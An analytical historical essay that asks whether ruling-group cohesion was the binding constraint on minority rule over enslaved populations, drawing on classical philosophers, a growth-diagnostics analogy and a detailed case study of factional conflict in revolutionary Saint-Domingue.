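# Elite cohesion and minority rule over enslaved majorities

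## What the claim says and what would make it true

Small groups of free or conquering people have held much larger populations in bondage, in some places for centuries. Historians attribute the end of such rule to troop shortages, foreign intervention, or successful revolts by the enslaved. Another explanation is that minority rule depended most on the rulers' cohesion. On this view, they could hold down a population many times their own size while they acted together, and their rule broke down mostly when they divided.

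The *ruling group* is all the free or conquering people who share in holding the enslaved down, whether or not they own anyone. A free man without slaves helped maintain the system when he rode on patrol or reported a runaway, and in a crisis he was as useful in a fight as a planter. A *revolt* is an armed rising of the enslaved, whatever its result. *Breakdown*, which is much rarer, means that the rulers permanently lose the power to hold a population in bondage.

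### Slave societies and conquest regimes

A slave society is one whose economy and political order rest on enslaved labour. Many societies have contained slaves without fitting that description. Moses Finley, a historian of the ancient world, drew the distinction, and Orlando Patterson follows him in *Slavery and Social Death*, calling Greece and Rome "genuine" slave societies because slavery was the base of their social and economic structure. Finley counted five slave societies: ancient Greece, ancient Rome, the colonial Caribbean, Brazil and the American South. Patterson counts more, among them Visigothic Spain and Viking Europe at certain periods. *What Is a Slave Society?* (2018), in which seventeen specialists debate Finley's scheme, makes a case for lengthening the list, and perhaps for replacing the yes-or-no test with degrees of "intensification". The exact border matters little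 to the question of how bondage ended, as long as the economic and political order depended on enslaved people heavily enough for a successful uprising to destroy it.

In a conquest regime, a conquering group rules a subjugated population, lives off it, and keeps it separate. The standard example is Sparta, where the full citizens, the Spartiates, lived on the work of the helots, the unfree farmers of Laconia and Messenia. A conquest regime can also be a slave society, and in both kinds of society the rulers must constantly watch the people who feed them.

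### Why rule by the few is a puzzle

Black people outnumbered white people ten to one in Jamaica, according to a 1980 review in *The New York Review of Books* of *From Rebellion to Revolution*, the historian Eugene Genovese's book on slave revolts. In the American South, whites were the majority in every state except South Carolina and Mississippi. But the Sea Islands and low country of South Carolina and Georgia resembled the West Indies. Slaves there outnumbered whites about nine to one and worked on unusually large plantations. Many wealthy planters stayed away for months at a time, and many of the slaves spoke their own language, Gullah. Yet in nearly two hundred years the district had only one major revolt, the Stono Rebellion of 1739. The reviewer calls this "something of a puzzle" and complains that Genovese does not raise it.

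The general puzzle is old. David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, thought nothing more surprising than the ease with which the few govern the many. Since force is always on the side of the governed, he reasoned, rulers have only opinion to support them. This reasoning can apply even to a plantation, where nobody supposed that the field hands approved, because the opinion that matters most under a harsh regime is that of those with the weapons, who Hume assumed would be people. His example was a sultan of Egypt, who might drive his subjects like animals against their will but still had to lead his mamluks, the soldiers who did the driving, "like men, by their opinion".

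For slavery in particular, the best ancient treatment is a thought experiment in Book IX of the *Republic*. Plato asks why a rich man in a city can own many slaves without fearing them, and answers that the whole city is united in protecting each owner. He then imagines a god carrying off a master of fifty slaves, with his family and property, into a wilderness where no free man can help. The master would live in terror of being murdered, and would have to flatter some of his slaves and promise them freedom, much against his will. His position would be even worse if the god surrounded him with neighbours who did not allow one man to own another. Since the ratio of slaves to masters is the same in the city and in the wilderness, the master's safety in the city must come from the other free men.

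Xenophon describes the same arrangement in *Hiero*, a dialogue about the miseries of despots. Citizens guard one another against their slaves without pay. A despot cannot count on his citizens, so he has to hire foreigners as a bodyguard, and their wages are among his largest and least avoidable expenses.

### Plato and Aristotle on united rulers

Plato also stated the general claim in its broadest form. In Book VIII of the *Republic*, Socrates asks how the best city could decay. He asks whether it is a simple and unvarying rule that revolution starts in the ruling class when its members fall out, and that while this class stays united, "however small it be", change is impossible. Glaucon agrees at once, and neither of them argues for the rule.

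Plato then describes how a conquest regime arises through decay, when quarrelling rulers make peace by subjugating everyone else. One party is drawn to money and land, the other to the old constitution. After a struggle they compromise, sharing out the land and houses among themselves, reducing their former friends and supporters to serfs, and devoting themselves to war and to keeping watch over these subjects. Paul Shorey, whose translation is used here, identifies the passage as an allusion to Sparta, but he warns against reading these pages as history, since Plato is describing, or satirizing, departures from an ideal.

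In *Politics*, Aristotle makes the more careful claim that an oligarchy at unity with itself is not easily destroyed from within. His example is Pharsalus, where a few men governed a large city because they had a good understanding among themselves. "Not easily" is much weaker than "impossible", and "from within" allows for defeat by foreign armies. Another translation makes this explicit with the words "without some external force". Aristotle took outside powers seriously, recalling that the Athenians used to put down oligarchies everywhere and the Spartans put down democracies.

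Aristotle also records cases that count against Plato's rule. At Erythrae a family called the Basilidae ruled well, but the people resented the narrowness of the government and changed it. At Thurii the notables had seized the land, and the people, trained by war, soon overpowered the notables' guards. Aristotle mentions no quarrel among the rulers in either place. W. L. Newman, a commentator on the *Politics* whom Shorey cites, concluded that Aristotle cannot have agreed with Plato on this point.

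Both philosophers were writing about constitutions in these passages, not the end of slavery, and the people Aristotle's oligarchs feared were mostly free men who might own arms and hope for office. The enslaved had fewer weapons and fewer allies, so united rulers ought to have been safer than the oligarchs of Pharsalus. But the enslaved also had far more to gain from a change, and no modest concession, such as a share in the magistracies, would have satisfied them. The claim about slavery therefore needs its own evidence. Historians do make this claim. EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, attributes the rapid spread of the 1791 revolt in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, mainly to "the masters' lack of cohesion".

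### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the argument runs like this.

1. Most of the enslaved would have left or risen if they had thought they could succeed.
2. The rulers could stop them only by acting together.
3. The other limits on the rulers' power, such as weapons, troops and the attitude of foreign states, were usually slack: they existed, but were not close enough to decide the outcome.
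4. Breakdown mostly followed a division among the rulers.
5. So cohesion was the binding constraint on minority rule.

The premise about what the enslaved wanted is the safest, though some people have denied it because large revolts were rare. After Nat Turner's revolt of 1831, a Virginia legislator assured his colleagues that the slave population was happy and harmless. Genovese replies, as the reviewer reports, that people who know they cannot win, and know what follows defeat, have good reason to stay quiet. He quotes a recruit to a slave rising in Missouri who had watched two masters shoot too often to doubt that they could kill. Slaves in the low country ran away in appreciable numbers only after federal troops invaded during the Civil War. This is a rough natural experiment, since the invasion improved their chances but presumably did not change what they wanted. The wider record of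 revolts can also test the premise, because if it is true, revolts should cluster where the odds improved.

Evidence that masters depended on one another's help has to come from places where that help failed, because where it never failed we can't know what would have happened without it. Two such places are Saint-Domingue, where the free population split into factions, and Sparta, where the number of citizens shrank.

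The claim depends most on the premise that the other limits were not binding, which is also the premise most open to attack. Foreign money or troops were involved near the decisive moment in all three of the best-known cases. The king of Spain hired insurgents in Saint-Domingue in 1793, the Union army marched into the American South, and an invasion led by Thebes preceded Sparta's loss of Messenia. If these interventions would have ended each regime however united its rulers were, cohesion did not decide the outcome.

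A few famous examples cannot establish that breakdown follows division among rulers. That requires counting, across a broad set of revolts, how often rulers divided and no breakdown followed, and how often a united ruling group lost control. Genovese lists eight conditions that favoured revolt, but declines to rank them: conflict within the ruling class, the ratio of black to white, the size of the holdings, the terrain, the share of African-born slaves, absentee ownership, hunger and economic distress, and the room for independent black leaders. Calling cohesion the binding constraint puts the first of these above the rest, at least for breakdown, which is a far stronger claim than saying that quarrels among masters favoured revolt.

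Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not necessarily follow. A war might both divide the rulers and arm the enslaved, in which case the division would be an effect of the war and not the cause of the outcome. Or the enslaved might cause the division by making bondage so hard to enforce that part of the ruling group gives up on it. The order of events would look the same, but resistance would be the underlying cause.

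### What cohesion is

Elite cohesion is the readiness of the ruling group's members to act together against the ruled, whether or not they like one another. Planters who despise one another, sue one another and vote against one another still have cohesion if they all turn out when the alarm bell rings instead of staying at home to guard their own families.

This makes cohesion hard to observe in quiet times. *Beyond Patronage* (Levitsky and Way 2012), a study of modern authoritarian parties, argues that a share in power and spoils may keep elites cooperating in normal times but often fails to do so in a crisis. It argues that the identities, norms and organizations that come out of long, violent struggle are a more reliable source of cohesion. Slave societies were very different from modern ruling parties, but if the argument applies to them, it suggests that shared profits from sugar or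 cotton would be a poor guide to how planters behaved during a revolt.

Legitimacy, the belief that the rulers have a right to rule, is one of several ideas that are easy to confuse with cohesion. It can produce cohesion, and *Regime legitimation, elite cohesion and the durability of autocratic regime types* (Kailitz and Stockemer, 2017) connects the two through self-interest, since some autocracies rest on a kind of legitimation that ties the ruling elite's fate to the regime's survival. But people don't always act on their beliefs, and a colonist may think slavery rightful yet refuse to march to the next parish to defend it.

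State strength is the government's capacity to tax, count, transport and supply. A strong state can have a divided ruling group whose sides fight for control of the state, while a weak state can rest on a close-knit community of armed settlers.

Elite cohesion also differs from the loyalty of hired soldiers, who can desert a united elite or keep obeying a divided one. In their later book, *Revolution and Dictatorship*, Levitsky and Way list a cohesive ruling elite and a powerful, loyal coercive apparatus as separate products of revolutionary conflict, and they treat elite defection and military coups as separate sources of breakdown. Aristotle observes that oligarchs at war who cannot trust the people have to hire mercenaries, and that the mercenaries' general often becomes a tyrant, as Timophanes did at Corinth.

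### Factions, regions and shrinkage

A *split* is a division in which part of the ruling group fights, abandons or stops helping another part. Splits can be factional or regional. Factions live among one another and compete for the same offices, courts and militia, as they did in Saint-Domingue. A regional split, like the one between North and South in the United States, separates people who govern different territories. Slaveholders in a breakaway region may be more united among themselves than before, but they lose the other region's help and may make an enemy of it.

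*Shrinkage* is a fall in the number of people who count as full members of the ruling group, with or without a quarrel. Sparta is the main case, but Aristotle gives clearer examples. Tarentum became a democracy because so many of its notables died in a battle with the Iapygians, a neighbouring people. Argos had to admit some of its *perioeci*, the dependent people of the surrounding country, to citizenship after losing an army to the Spartan king Cleomenes. Neither story involves a quarrel within the ruling group, and the survivors may have been fully united, but there were too few of them.

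A decline in the number of citizens therefore supports the claim about cohesion only in special cases, such as when citizens were excluding one another from full membership. If every decline counted as a failure of unity, the claim would be true by definition.

### What "binding constraint" means

The term "binding constraint" comes from optimization, the mathematics of finding the best result within given limits. If a bakery has flour for a hundred loaves a day but an oven that can bake only sixty, the oven is the binding constraint. A slightly larger oven would allow the bakery to make more bread, but more flour would not, so the flour is a slack constraint. If the oven could bake a hundred and fifty loaves, the flour would bind instead, so whether a constraint binds depends on the time and circumstances.

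Economists brought the idea into the study of poor countries. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, argued that governments with limited political capital should stop working through long lists of reforms and look for the constraint whose removal would bring the largest gain. They picture an economy full of distortions, each of size τ, and ask how welfare u changes when a single distortion j changes a little:

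du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ · ∂(μˢᵢ − μᵖᵢ)/∂τⱼ

λⱼ measures the direct gain from easing distortion j. When that distortion is absent, λⱼ is zero and the constraint no longer binds. The sum adds up the side effects. Easing one distortion can widen or narrow the gaps elsewhere between μˢ, the value society places on one more unit of an activity, and μᵖ, the value private people place on it. Since these side effects are nearly impossible to work out in advance, the three economists recommend easing the distortion with the largest λ.

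Two points carry over to minority rule. First, the most obvious distortion may not be the most binding one. A country may tax foreign borrowing heavily, but abolishing the tax may do almost nothing if firms have no projects to invest in. Being outnumbered ten to one is a planter class's most obvious weakness, but a somewhat better ratio might still have changed very little. Second, side effects matter. A quarrel among colonists could discourage the home government from sending troops, or could bring the troops sooner. Part of what looks like the effect of cohesion would then come from the home government's decision about troops.

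Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, use four signs of a binding constraint that go back to Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner: the scarce factor should have a high price, outcomes should change when its supply changes, people should try to get around the shortage, and those who need little of it should do well where others struggle. For cohesion, the evidence would be rulers who gave up a great deal for unity, control that weakened when unity did, efforts to replace unreliable fellow citizens with hired men (Xenophon's despot is an example), and regimes that needed little unity and lasted longer because of it. Santos and Hani add that scarcity is always relative to the other factors. Studying cohesion alone therefore cannot show that it was binding.

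Valerie Mercer-Blackman's *Constraints to growth*, an article on how development banks use the method, reports that in practice the method seldom yields priorities, because almost any problem can be made to look like a major constraint in some context. Historians run the same risk, because they can find a quarrel, a shortage of troops, a hostile neighbour and a restless population in the last years of any slave regime.

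### An inequality to think with

A small formula shows how the pieces fit. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has estimated it for a real colony. Suppose that rule holds while

c·k·R + k·T ≥ a·N

R is the number of armed free people, and c is the share of them who act together. Each of these people can match k insurgents because of better weapons, horses and training. T is the number of outside troops, assumed for simplicity to be as effective as the armed free people. N is the number of enslaved adults, and a is the share of them able to rise at once. The left side is the number of insurgents the rulers can handle, and the right side is the number they face.

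Let R be 10,000, k be 5, N be 200,000 and a be 0.1. The rulers then face 20,000 insurgents.

| Situation | Insurgents the rulers can match | Insurgents they face | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the free act together (c = 1, T = 0) | 50,000 | 20,000 | Rule holds |
| Three in ten act together (c = 0.3, T = 0) | 15,000 | 20,000 | Rule fails |
| Three in ten, with 2,000 outside troops | 25,000 | 20,000 | Rule holds |

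The enslaved outnumber the armed free by twenty to one in every case, and rule holds in two cases out of three. Without outside troops, the tipping point for cohesion is c = 0.4. Changes in cohesion affect whether rule holds only near that point. A ruling group of this kind could therefore lose the help of more than half its members and stay in power, which is one reason to expect that many splits had no effect.

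The formula also creates a difficulty for the claim, because changing one term can have the same effect as changing another. With three in ten acting together, better weapons would have saved the regime just as well, since raising k from 5 to 7 gives 21,000. Cutting R to 3,000 while everybody stays loyal gives 15,000, the same result as the split. The arithmetic alone therefore gives no reason to single out cohesion, and the claim has to rest on cohesion being the term that actually changed. That argument is reasonable up to a point, since a quarrel can take c from 1 to 0.3 within months, while the number of free people, the number of slaves and the quality of weapons usually change over decades. But outside force and the organization of the enslaved can change just as fast, which makes them the serious rival explanations. Troops can arrive or leave by ship, and the share of the enslaved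 able to rise together can jump when they find leaders, arms or a plan.

The numbers help to separate a binding constraint from three other things.

- **A necessary condition** is something rule cannot do without. Cohesion fails this test, because 4,000 outside troops could match all 20,000 insurgents even if no free colonist lifted a finger.
- **A sufficient condition** guarantees the result. Cohesion fails here as well: if a rises to 0.3, the rulers face 60,000 insurgents and lose with every free person in the field. Plato's rule treats unity as sufficient for stability, and Aristotle's treats it as nearly sufficient against enemies at home.
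- **A trigger** is the event that sets off a revolt on a particular day, such as a rumour of emancipation or an execution. The same trigger can pass without effect in a year when the rulers have plenty to spare and bring them down in a year when they have nothing.

The claim that cohesion was the binding constraint is weaker than Plato's. It allows exceptions in both directions, and it is true if, in most real cases, cohesion (c) determined the outcome and the other terms were too far from any threshold to change it.

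The formula leaves out a good deal. Fighting strength is not proportional to the number of fighters, insurgents seldom meet their opponents all at once, and c does not distinguish colonists who stay at home from those who change sides.

### How a split can free the ruled

That last omission matters because a split among the rulers can work in two distinct ways. In one, suppression lapses, so c in the formula falls. Patrols stop riding, the militia of one district will not cross into the next, and the enslaved use the opening, though none of the rulers wanted this.

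In the other, a faction bids for the help of the enslaved against its rivals by offering arms, pay or freedom. Plato's master in the wilderness makes such promises out of pure fear. Aristotle describes the political version, in which some oligarchs try to narrow the government and those who want equal rights have to call in the people. Bidding raises a as well as lowering c, so it can end the regime while most of the ruling group still holds together. Suppose seven in ten free people hold together and can match 35,000 insurgents. If suppression merely lapses elsewhere, they face 20,000 and survive. If the other three in ten arm and organize enough of the enslaved to double a, they face 40,000 and lose.

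Aristotle's account of Cnidos has elements of both. The notables quarrelled because only a few of them shared in the government. The people took advantage of the quarrel, chose one of the notables as their leader, and attacked and defeated the divided oligarchs.

The two mechanisms leave different evidence. Lapsed suppression leaves empty posts, unanswered calls for help and runaways whom no one pursues. Bidding leaves proclamations, enlistments and promises of freedom, often with dates. Bidding also gives enslaved people bargaining power, so the terms on which they gain freedom may depend on which mechanism was at work.

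### When a division counts as evidence

Aristotle says that the few rulers of Pharsalus controlled a large city because they understood one another, but his only evidence of this understanding is that they stayed in control. Defending the claim about cohesion in the same way, by calling regimes united whenever they lasted and divided whenever they fell, would make it uninformative because it would fit any possible history.

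To avoid circular reasoning, historians must identify a split among the rulers from evidence that predates the breakdown and is independent of it. Rival assemblies, armed clashes between free people, a refusal to send militia, an act of secession or an offer of freedom to the other side's slaves all count if records date them to before the rulers lost control. The collapse of suppression does not prove that the rulers had divided, because it is what the claim is meant to explain. Ordinary disputes over taxes or office don't count either, unless some members of the ruling group went on to fight, abandon or stop helping others. Historians must also look for such splits in regimes that survived.

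The rule establishes the order of events but not their cause. A revolt may begin under united rulers, last a year, and divide them before they lose control. That split passes the test because it precedes the breakdown, but the revolt came first and may have caused the split. In such cases the historian also needs to know when the revolt began and what the rulers were quarrelling about before it.

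## Factions among the free in Saint-Domingue

The free people of Saint-Domingue took up arms against one another more than a year before the slaves of the northern plain rose in August 1791, so their conflict could have caused the uprising and the later end of slavery. It is harder to establish that it did. Slavery lasted for two years after the uprising began, and in that time the insurgents built an army and France went to war with Spain and Britain, which could also help explain abolition.

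### The population and what the free wanted

Nobody knows exactly how many people lived in the colony in 1789. *Fall of Ancient Régime at Saint Domingue* (Budil 2011) gives low figures from official data for 1788. *The Free Men of Colour and the Revolution in Saint Domingue, 1789-1792* (Stein) relies on Moreau de Saint-Méry, a colonial lawyer whose parish-by-parish figures add up to far fewer people than the totals he gives elsewhere. *The French Colonial Question and the Disintegration of White Supremacy* (Herrmann 2005) gives the highest number of slaves.

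| Source | Whites | Free people of colour | Enslaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budil, official data for 1788 | 28,000 | 22,000 | 405,000 |
| Stein, Moreau's parish figures | 33,653 | 23,424 | 425,146 |
| Stein, Moreau's stated totals | 40,000 | 27,500 | 452,000–462,000 |
| Herrmann | 31,000 | 28,000 | almost 500,000 |

Stein suspects that writers of the time inflated the number of whites and undercounted everyone else. By any of these counts, the colony had between eleven and sixteen slaves for each white person, and roughly seven or eight for each free person. Free people of colour made up at least two-fifths of the free population. If the two groups would not fight on the same side, the colony lost close to half its possible defenders.

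The great planters, or *grands blancs*, were deep in debt to French merchants, who held a legal monopoly on the colony's trade. They wanted an elected colonial government that would open the ports to all nations, and they expected to run it. The poorer whites, or *petits blancs*, were artisans, shopkeepers, overseers and labourers. According to Stein, they wanted a popular state for whites only and favoured full independence. They also hated the free people of colour, who competed with them for work and land and were often richer.

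Royal officials wanted to keep the colony French. According to Bryan Edwards's *An Historical Survey of the French Colony in the Island of St. Domingo* (1797), most army officers sided with them because they were used to commanding and resented the overthrow of the old system of obedience.

The free people of colour wanted a man's standing to depend on wealth, not race. Julien Raimond, their spokesman in Paris, claimed that they owned more than half the land and a third of the slaves. Stein thinks this an exaggeration, but many certainly did own plantations and slaves, and they had long served the colony by hunting runaways. They did not ask for the abolition of slavery, so the four groups did not disagree on the issue that mattered most to the enslaved.

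The whites were also divided by district. Gliech, in *L'insurrection des esclaves de Saint-Domingue et l'effondrement du pouvoir blanc*, describes a planter class with few local ties. More than two-thirds of the rich colonists were born in Europe. Mountains separated the three provinces, the North, the West and the South, and only 4 per cent of landowners had property in more than one. Every white man over sixteen had a gun, and in 1786 there were 34,409 lawsuits among some 40,000 white inhabitants, many over boundaries and water. The royal government had an interest in these disputes, since vague land grants kept colonists dependent on it as the arbiter.

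### From rival assemblies to a mutiny

Early in 1790 the colonists elected an assembly, which met in April at Saint-Marc, a port in the West. Its hall carried the motto "Notre union fait notre force" ("our unity is our strength"). Dubois (2004), in *Avengers of the New World*, explains that all whites with a year's residence could vote, but free people of colour could not, however rich they were. This exclusion held rich and poor whites together for the moment. The assembly then gave itself control over the colony's laws and trade and opened the ports to foreigners.

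The governor would not tolerate this, and neither would the North's own provincial assembly, where merchants and wealthy planters with close ties to France were strong. Troops marched on Saint-Marc from two directions in the summer of 1790. Eighty-five deputies escaped to France on a warship whose sailors had mutinied. In Port-au-Prince the officer in charge invited veterans of the free-coloured militia to join his white soldiers. The royal party was thus already seeking help across the colour line, though from men who had strong reasons to preserve slavery.

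The National Assembly in Paris had left the position of these men unclear. Its instructions of March 1790 gave the vote to "all people" over twenty-five who owned property, without mentioning colour. Vincent Ogé, a coffee merchant of mixed descent who had lobbied in Paris with Raimond, returned in October, raised several hundred men in the hills of the North, and demanded that the authorities apply the instructions to all free people. He refused to recruit slaves, but according to Country Studies, an online reference series, the white militia reinforced itself with a corps of black volunteers. Stein observes that each side said it was fighting to prevent a slave revolt. Ogé lost and fled to Spanish Santo Domingo. The Spanish handed him over, and in February 1791 the colonial authorities broke him on the wheel.

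A week or so later, army discipline broke down in Port-au-Prince. Colonel Mauduit, a royalist with ties to the king's brother, the Count of Artois, commanded the regular regiment there. In July 1790 his men had broken up a committee of the Saint-Marc party and carried off the colours of a national guard detachment. Edwards reports that national guards throughout the colony took this as an unpardonable insult, and that only the regiment's superior discipline kept them from revenge. On 3 March 1791 two fresh battalions arrived from France. Governor Blanchelande tried to send them on to another port, but some refused to sail. The next day the troops mutinied. Mauduit's own men turned on him and killed him, radical *petits blancs* took over the town, and the governor moved to Cap Français, or Le Cap, the chief city of the North.

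The town's new rulers welcomed the removal of Mauduit's regiment to France. The colony had entered the revolution with two regular regiments and about 300 gunners, so it lost roughly half its permanent garrison. This was a clear case of suppression lapsing, because nobody in the quarrel meant to help the slaves. The new battalions did not make up the loss. Stein quotes a plantation manager in the West who, in October, expected no help against a slave revolt from soldiers who had never stopped stirring up trouble.

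News of Ogé's death moved opinion in Paris. On 15 May 1791 the National Assembly gave political rights to free people of colour whose parents had both been free. Many historians have said that only a few hundred men qualified, while Raimond believed that most free people of colour did. The number hardly mattered in practice. Blanchelande wrote that he could not enforce the decree, and furious colonists talked of calling in the English. Armed bands of free men of colour began to gather around Port-au-Prince.

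Still, the masters had not lost control of the plantations. Free men of colour in the South had turned down an offer from several hundred slave conspirators in January, and the authorities arrested the leaders. In June and July colonists put down small risings near Port-au-Prince, in the district where free people were most divided.

### August 1791

On 14 August about 200 slaves from plantations across the northern plain met on an estate at Morne-Rouge. Most were drivers, coachmen or others whose masters trusted them to move about. According to the online article *1791 slave rebellion*, the historian David Geggus thinks that those present decided on revolt after a discussion, while Dubois thinks that they met to settle final plans. Dubois also notes that the rising was probably planned for the night before the colony's new assembly was to gather in Le Cap on 25 August, when it might have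 caught the whole political leadership in one town.

The uprising began two days early, on the night of 22 August, after some slaves had acted too soon. One estimate put the insurgents at 2,000 on 23 August and 10,000 on the 27th. In eight days they destroyed 184 plantations. By the end of September, at least 20,000 insurgents, and perhaps as many as 80,000, were in the camps.

A slave caught setting fire to a building on 16 August had revealed the plot to whites and named accomplices, but the accomplices denied everything and their manager believed them. This failure to heed a warning had nothing to do with faction, but other failures did. Gliech cites Gros, a local official whom the insurgents captured, on why several northern parishes refused to coordinate their defence: the people of Grande Rivière were enemies of those of Dondon, who detested those of Marmelade.

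Two experienced officers, the marquis de Rouvray and Anne-Louis de Tousard, told the assembly in Le Cap that it could not defeat the revolt without the free people of colour, who knew the country and could stand the climate. The assembly would not discuss the status of free people of colour until the revolt was over. The officers best placed to judge thought more unity would change the result, as one would expect if division among the free was the main obstacle to winning.

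But this explanation fits the geography poorly, because the revolt began in the province where the free were least divided. Stein describes Le Cap as firmly controlled by planters and merchants. In the northern plain, free men of colour reacted quietly to the failure of the May decree, then bore the brunt of the fighting against the slaves. In the West and South, where whites and free people of colour were soon at open war, there was no general slave rising in 1791. If a quarrel among the free were enough to start a general rising, one should have started around Port-au-Prince.

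The North had other things that favoured revolt, above all its great sugar estates. It produced 53 of the colony's 70 million pounds of clayed sugar, and Gliech, following Geggus, connects large gangs of workers with frequent rebellion. The divisions elsewhere kept help away, since Gliech says that the combatants in the West and South hardly cared what was happening in the North. Disunity therefore explains why nobody crushed the revolt much better than it explains why the slaves rose there.

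### How the insurgents used the quarrel

White "patriots", who supported the revolution in France, accused royalists of arming the slaves, and royalists made the same charge against patriots. EHNE gives some credit to the charge against the royalists, saying they hoped a scare would restore order and then lost control of it. Such claims call for caution because, as Dubois points out, most descriptions of the insurgents come from hostile witnesses who wanted to blame one white party or another.

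The insurgent leaders presented themselves as royalists. Jean-François Papillon, the most important of them by late 1791, wore the cross of Saint-Louis, a royal military order. His officers called themselves the army of the king, and some bands flew the fleur-de-lis. This helped them with the Spanish across the border, who traded arms and powder for plunder and liked to deal with defenders of church and king. It also suited negotiation, since Catholic priests carried the leaders' messages. After routing a column in the South in 1792, insurgents cheered for the king and Governor Blanchelande to make the whites suspect traitors in their own ranks. Jean-Philippe Garran-Coulon, who wrote the official French report on these events in the 1790s, found it unsurprising that the slaves tried to widen the division among their enemies.

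In late 1791 the rebel commanders Jean-François and Georges Biassou tried to negotiate peace. In an early proposal, according to EHNE, they sought an amnesty, freedom for 50 leaders and 400 officers, and an end to whipping and solitary confinement. In return, Jean-François would use his influence to bring the other rebels back to work. Civil commissioners newly arrived from Paris were willing to negotiate, but the colonial assembly refused to bargain with rebels. The commissioners could not easily overrule it, because the National Assembly had just given colonial assemblies power over the status of slaves and free people of colour.

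A split between the authorities thus wrecked a settlement that might have kept almost all enslaved people in slavery. The settlement might have failed anyway, because the insurgent leaders could not commit their followers to it. When a party set out for Le Cap to return white prisoners, a crowd of insurgents stopped it with drawn swords and threatened to send only the prisoners' heads.

### Both sides arm slaves

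In the West, the free people of colour recruited several hundred rebel slaves, which Ogé had refused to do, and promised them freedom. These recruits were nicknamed the Swiss, after the French king's mercenaries. Together they beat a white force from Port-au-Prince in early September 1791, setting fire to the cane where many of the whites had taken cover. Rich whites in the town then signed an agreement that conceded political equality, but *petits blancs* repudiated it when they regained power. Port-au-Prince changed hands four times between 22 August and 21 November, and the last change ended with a massacre and a fire that destroyed much of the town.

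The free factions competed for the help of the enslaved but did not always keep their promises to them. As part of the autumn peace, the leaders of the free people of colour agreed to deport the Swiss, enslaved men who had fought on their side. A ship's captain abandoned the Swiss on the coast of Jamaica, and the British sent them back. Most died as prisoners in a remote harbour, including sixty who were executed.

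Later attempts by the free factions to enlist slaves were harder to reverse. Whites in Port-au-Prince formed a "Company of Africans" from urban slaves. The authorities at Les Cayes, in the South, ordered that one slave in ten be recruited. In March 1792, agents of the free people of colour helped rouse some 10,000 to 15,000 slaves, who overwhelmed the Port-au-Prince forces at Croix-des-Bouquets. The slaves' leader, Hyacinthe, then helped return them to the plantations, and he and several hundred other leaders received their freedom for policing the rest. One planter complained that slaves who had left for the camps had become "accustomed to thinking".

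Herrmann argues that an open alliance between free people of colour and slaves destroyed white power by April 1792. That fits parts of the West and South, but not the northern plain, where the two groups were killing each other.

The places where the free made peace provide better evidence that cohesion mattered. By early 1792 planters in most of the West, and in the outlying parishes of the North, had signed treaties giving up racial supremacy to keep their estates. According to Stein, the struggle in most of the West then continued in relative peace. At Fort Dauphin, where the parties signed nothing, free men of colour burned the plantations. White planters gave up a great deal for unity, and they seem to have gained something from it, though part of what they sought was the other side's promise not to start slave revolts itself.

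On 4 April 1792 the legislature in Paris extended the same measure to the whole colony, giving all free people of colour full political rights. The aim, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Outbreak of Revolt*, was to win their loyalty and their help against the slaves. If disunity was what had kept the masters from regaining control, they should now have regained it.

In the North, General Laveaux began retaking the insurgents' main positions in November 1792, and the insurgents fell back towards Spanish territory. He kept his men on the march partly to get them out of town barracks, where agitators from both white parties were trying to influence them. The campaign in the South went worse. In the summer of 1792 a joint force of white and free-coloured troops attacked a mountain stronghold at Les Platons and failed, with the loss of 200 white soldiers. The provincial assembly eventually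 offered several hundred of the defenders their freedom.

In early 1793 France and Spain went to war, and the northern insurgents, who had been defeated but not destroyed, joined the Spanish side for pay. The fairest test of restored unity among the free therefore lasted only a few months before Spain's involvement ended it.

### Cap Français, June 1793

Léger-Félicité Sonthonax and Étienne Polverel, the commissioners France sent to enforce the April law, were radical republicans. They deported white opponents and relied increasingly on the free people of colour. In May 1793 a new governor, General François-Thomas Galbaud, reached Le Cap. He had family property in the colony, and the white colonists saw him as their champion. The commissioners dismissed him and ordered him back to France.

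On 20 June, before the fleet sailed, Galbaud led its sailors ashore, along with colonists whom the commissioners had been about to deport. Free-coloured troops defended the commissioners but lost ground. The commissioners then offered freedom and citizenship to slaves who would fight for the Republic, and insurgent bands from outside the town joined them. Galbaud's men fled to the ships. Most of Le Cap burned, and thousands of white refugees left with the fleet for the United States.

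The emancipations of 1793 were as clear a case as any in the colony's history of a faction offering freedom to win help. On 29 August 1793 Sonthonax extended freedom to every slave in the North, and by the end of October Polverel had done the same for the West and South. In February 1794 the Convention in Paris abolished slavery in all the French colonies.

Stein calls the August decree a last-ditch effort to keep the colony both French and revolutionary. Galbaud was only one of the threats the commissioners faced. Spain was paying the insurgents' best-known commanders, and Jean-François and Biassou stayed with Spain even after the commissioners' offer. Planters were inviting a British invasion. The commissioners were short of white troops, and the men they hoped to recruit had been at war for two years. In 1791 a faction had been able to promise a few hundred slaves freedom and then ship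 them away, but by 1793 an offer short of general freedom was unlikely to be enough.

The insurgents also partly caused the quarrel between Galbaud and the commissioners. The two sides fell out over a policy of alliance with free people of colour, which Paris had adopted because of the slave revolt. Without the rising of 1791, it is hard to see what they would have fought about. The assemblies of 1790 and the killing of Mauduit are independent evidence for the claim about cohesion. The fight at Le Cap is much weaker evidence, although it came closest to the event that the claim has to explain.

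### What other historians stress

Gliech makes the strongest case for disunity. He argues that the machinery of repression stayed intact or recovered quickly in most slave revolts, but not in Saint-Domingue. He calls the collapse of white power the *sine qua non* of the revolution's success, though he also credits the insurgents' courage and Toussaint Louverture's generalship. In *Curaçao in the Age of Revolutions, 1795–1800*, Klooster and Oostindie (2011) report a similar view from Geggus, that by weakening colonial power and dividing the free, the French Revolution enabled slaves in many places to rebel.

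Other French colonies went through the same revolution, however, and Gliech himself notes that their slave societies survived it. In Martinique, the closest comparison, planters fought a civil war against the townspeople of Saint-Pierre in 1790 and 1791, and slavery continued. Division among the masters was therefore not enough to end slavery, and something else must explain why Saint-Domingue turned out differently.

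Rumour helps to explain why slaves dared to act, but it looks more like a trigger than a cause of their victory. The slaves who met on 14 August heard a statement that the king and the National Assembly had abolished the whip and granted three free days a week, and that the masters were refusing to obey. Klooster and Oostindie describe a similar "monarchist" rumour, which circulated in many colonies, that the king had freed the slaves outright. Slaves in Martinique rose after hearing such a rumour in August 1789, but they did not bring down slavery.

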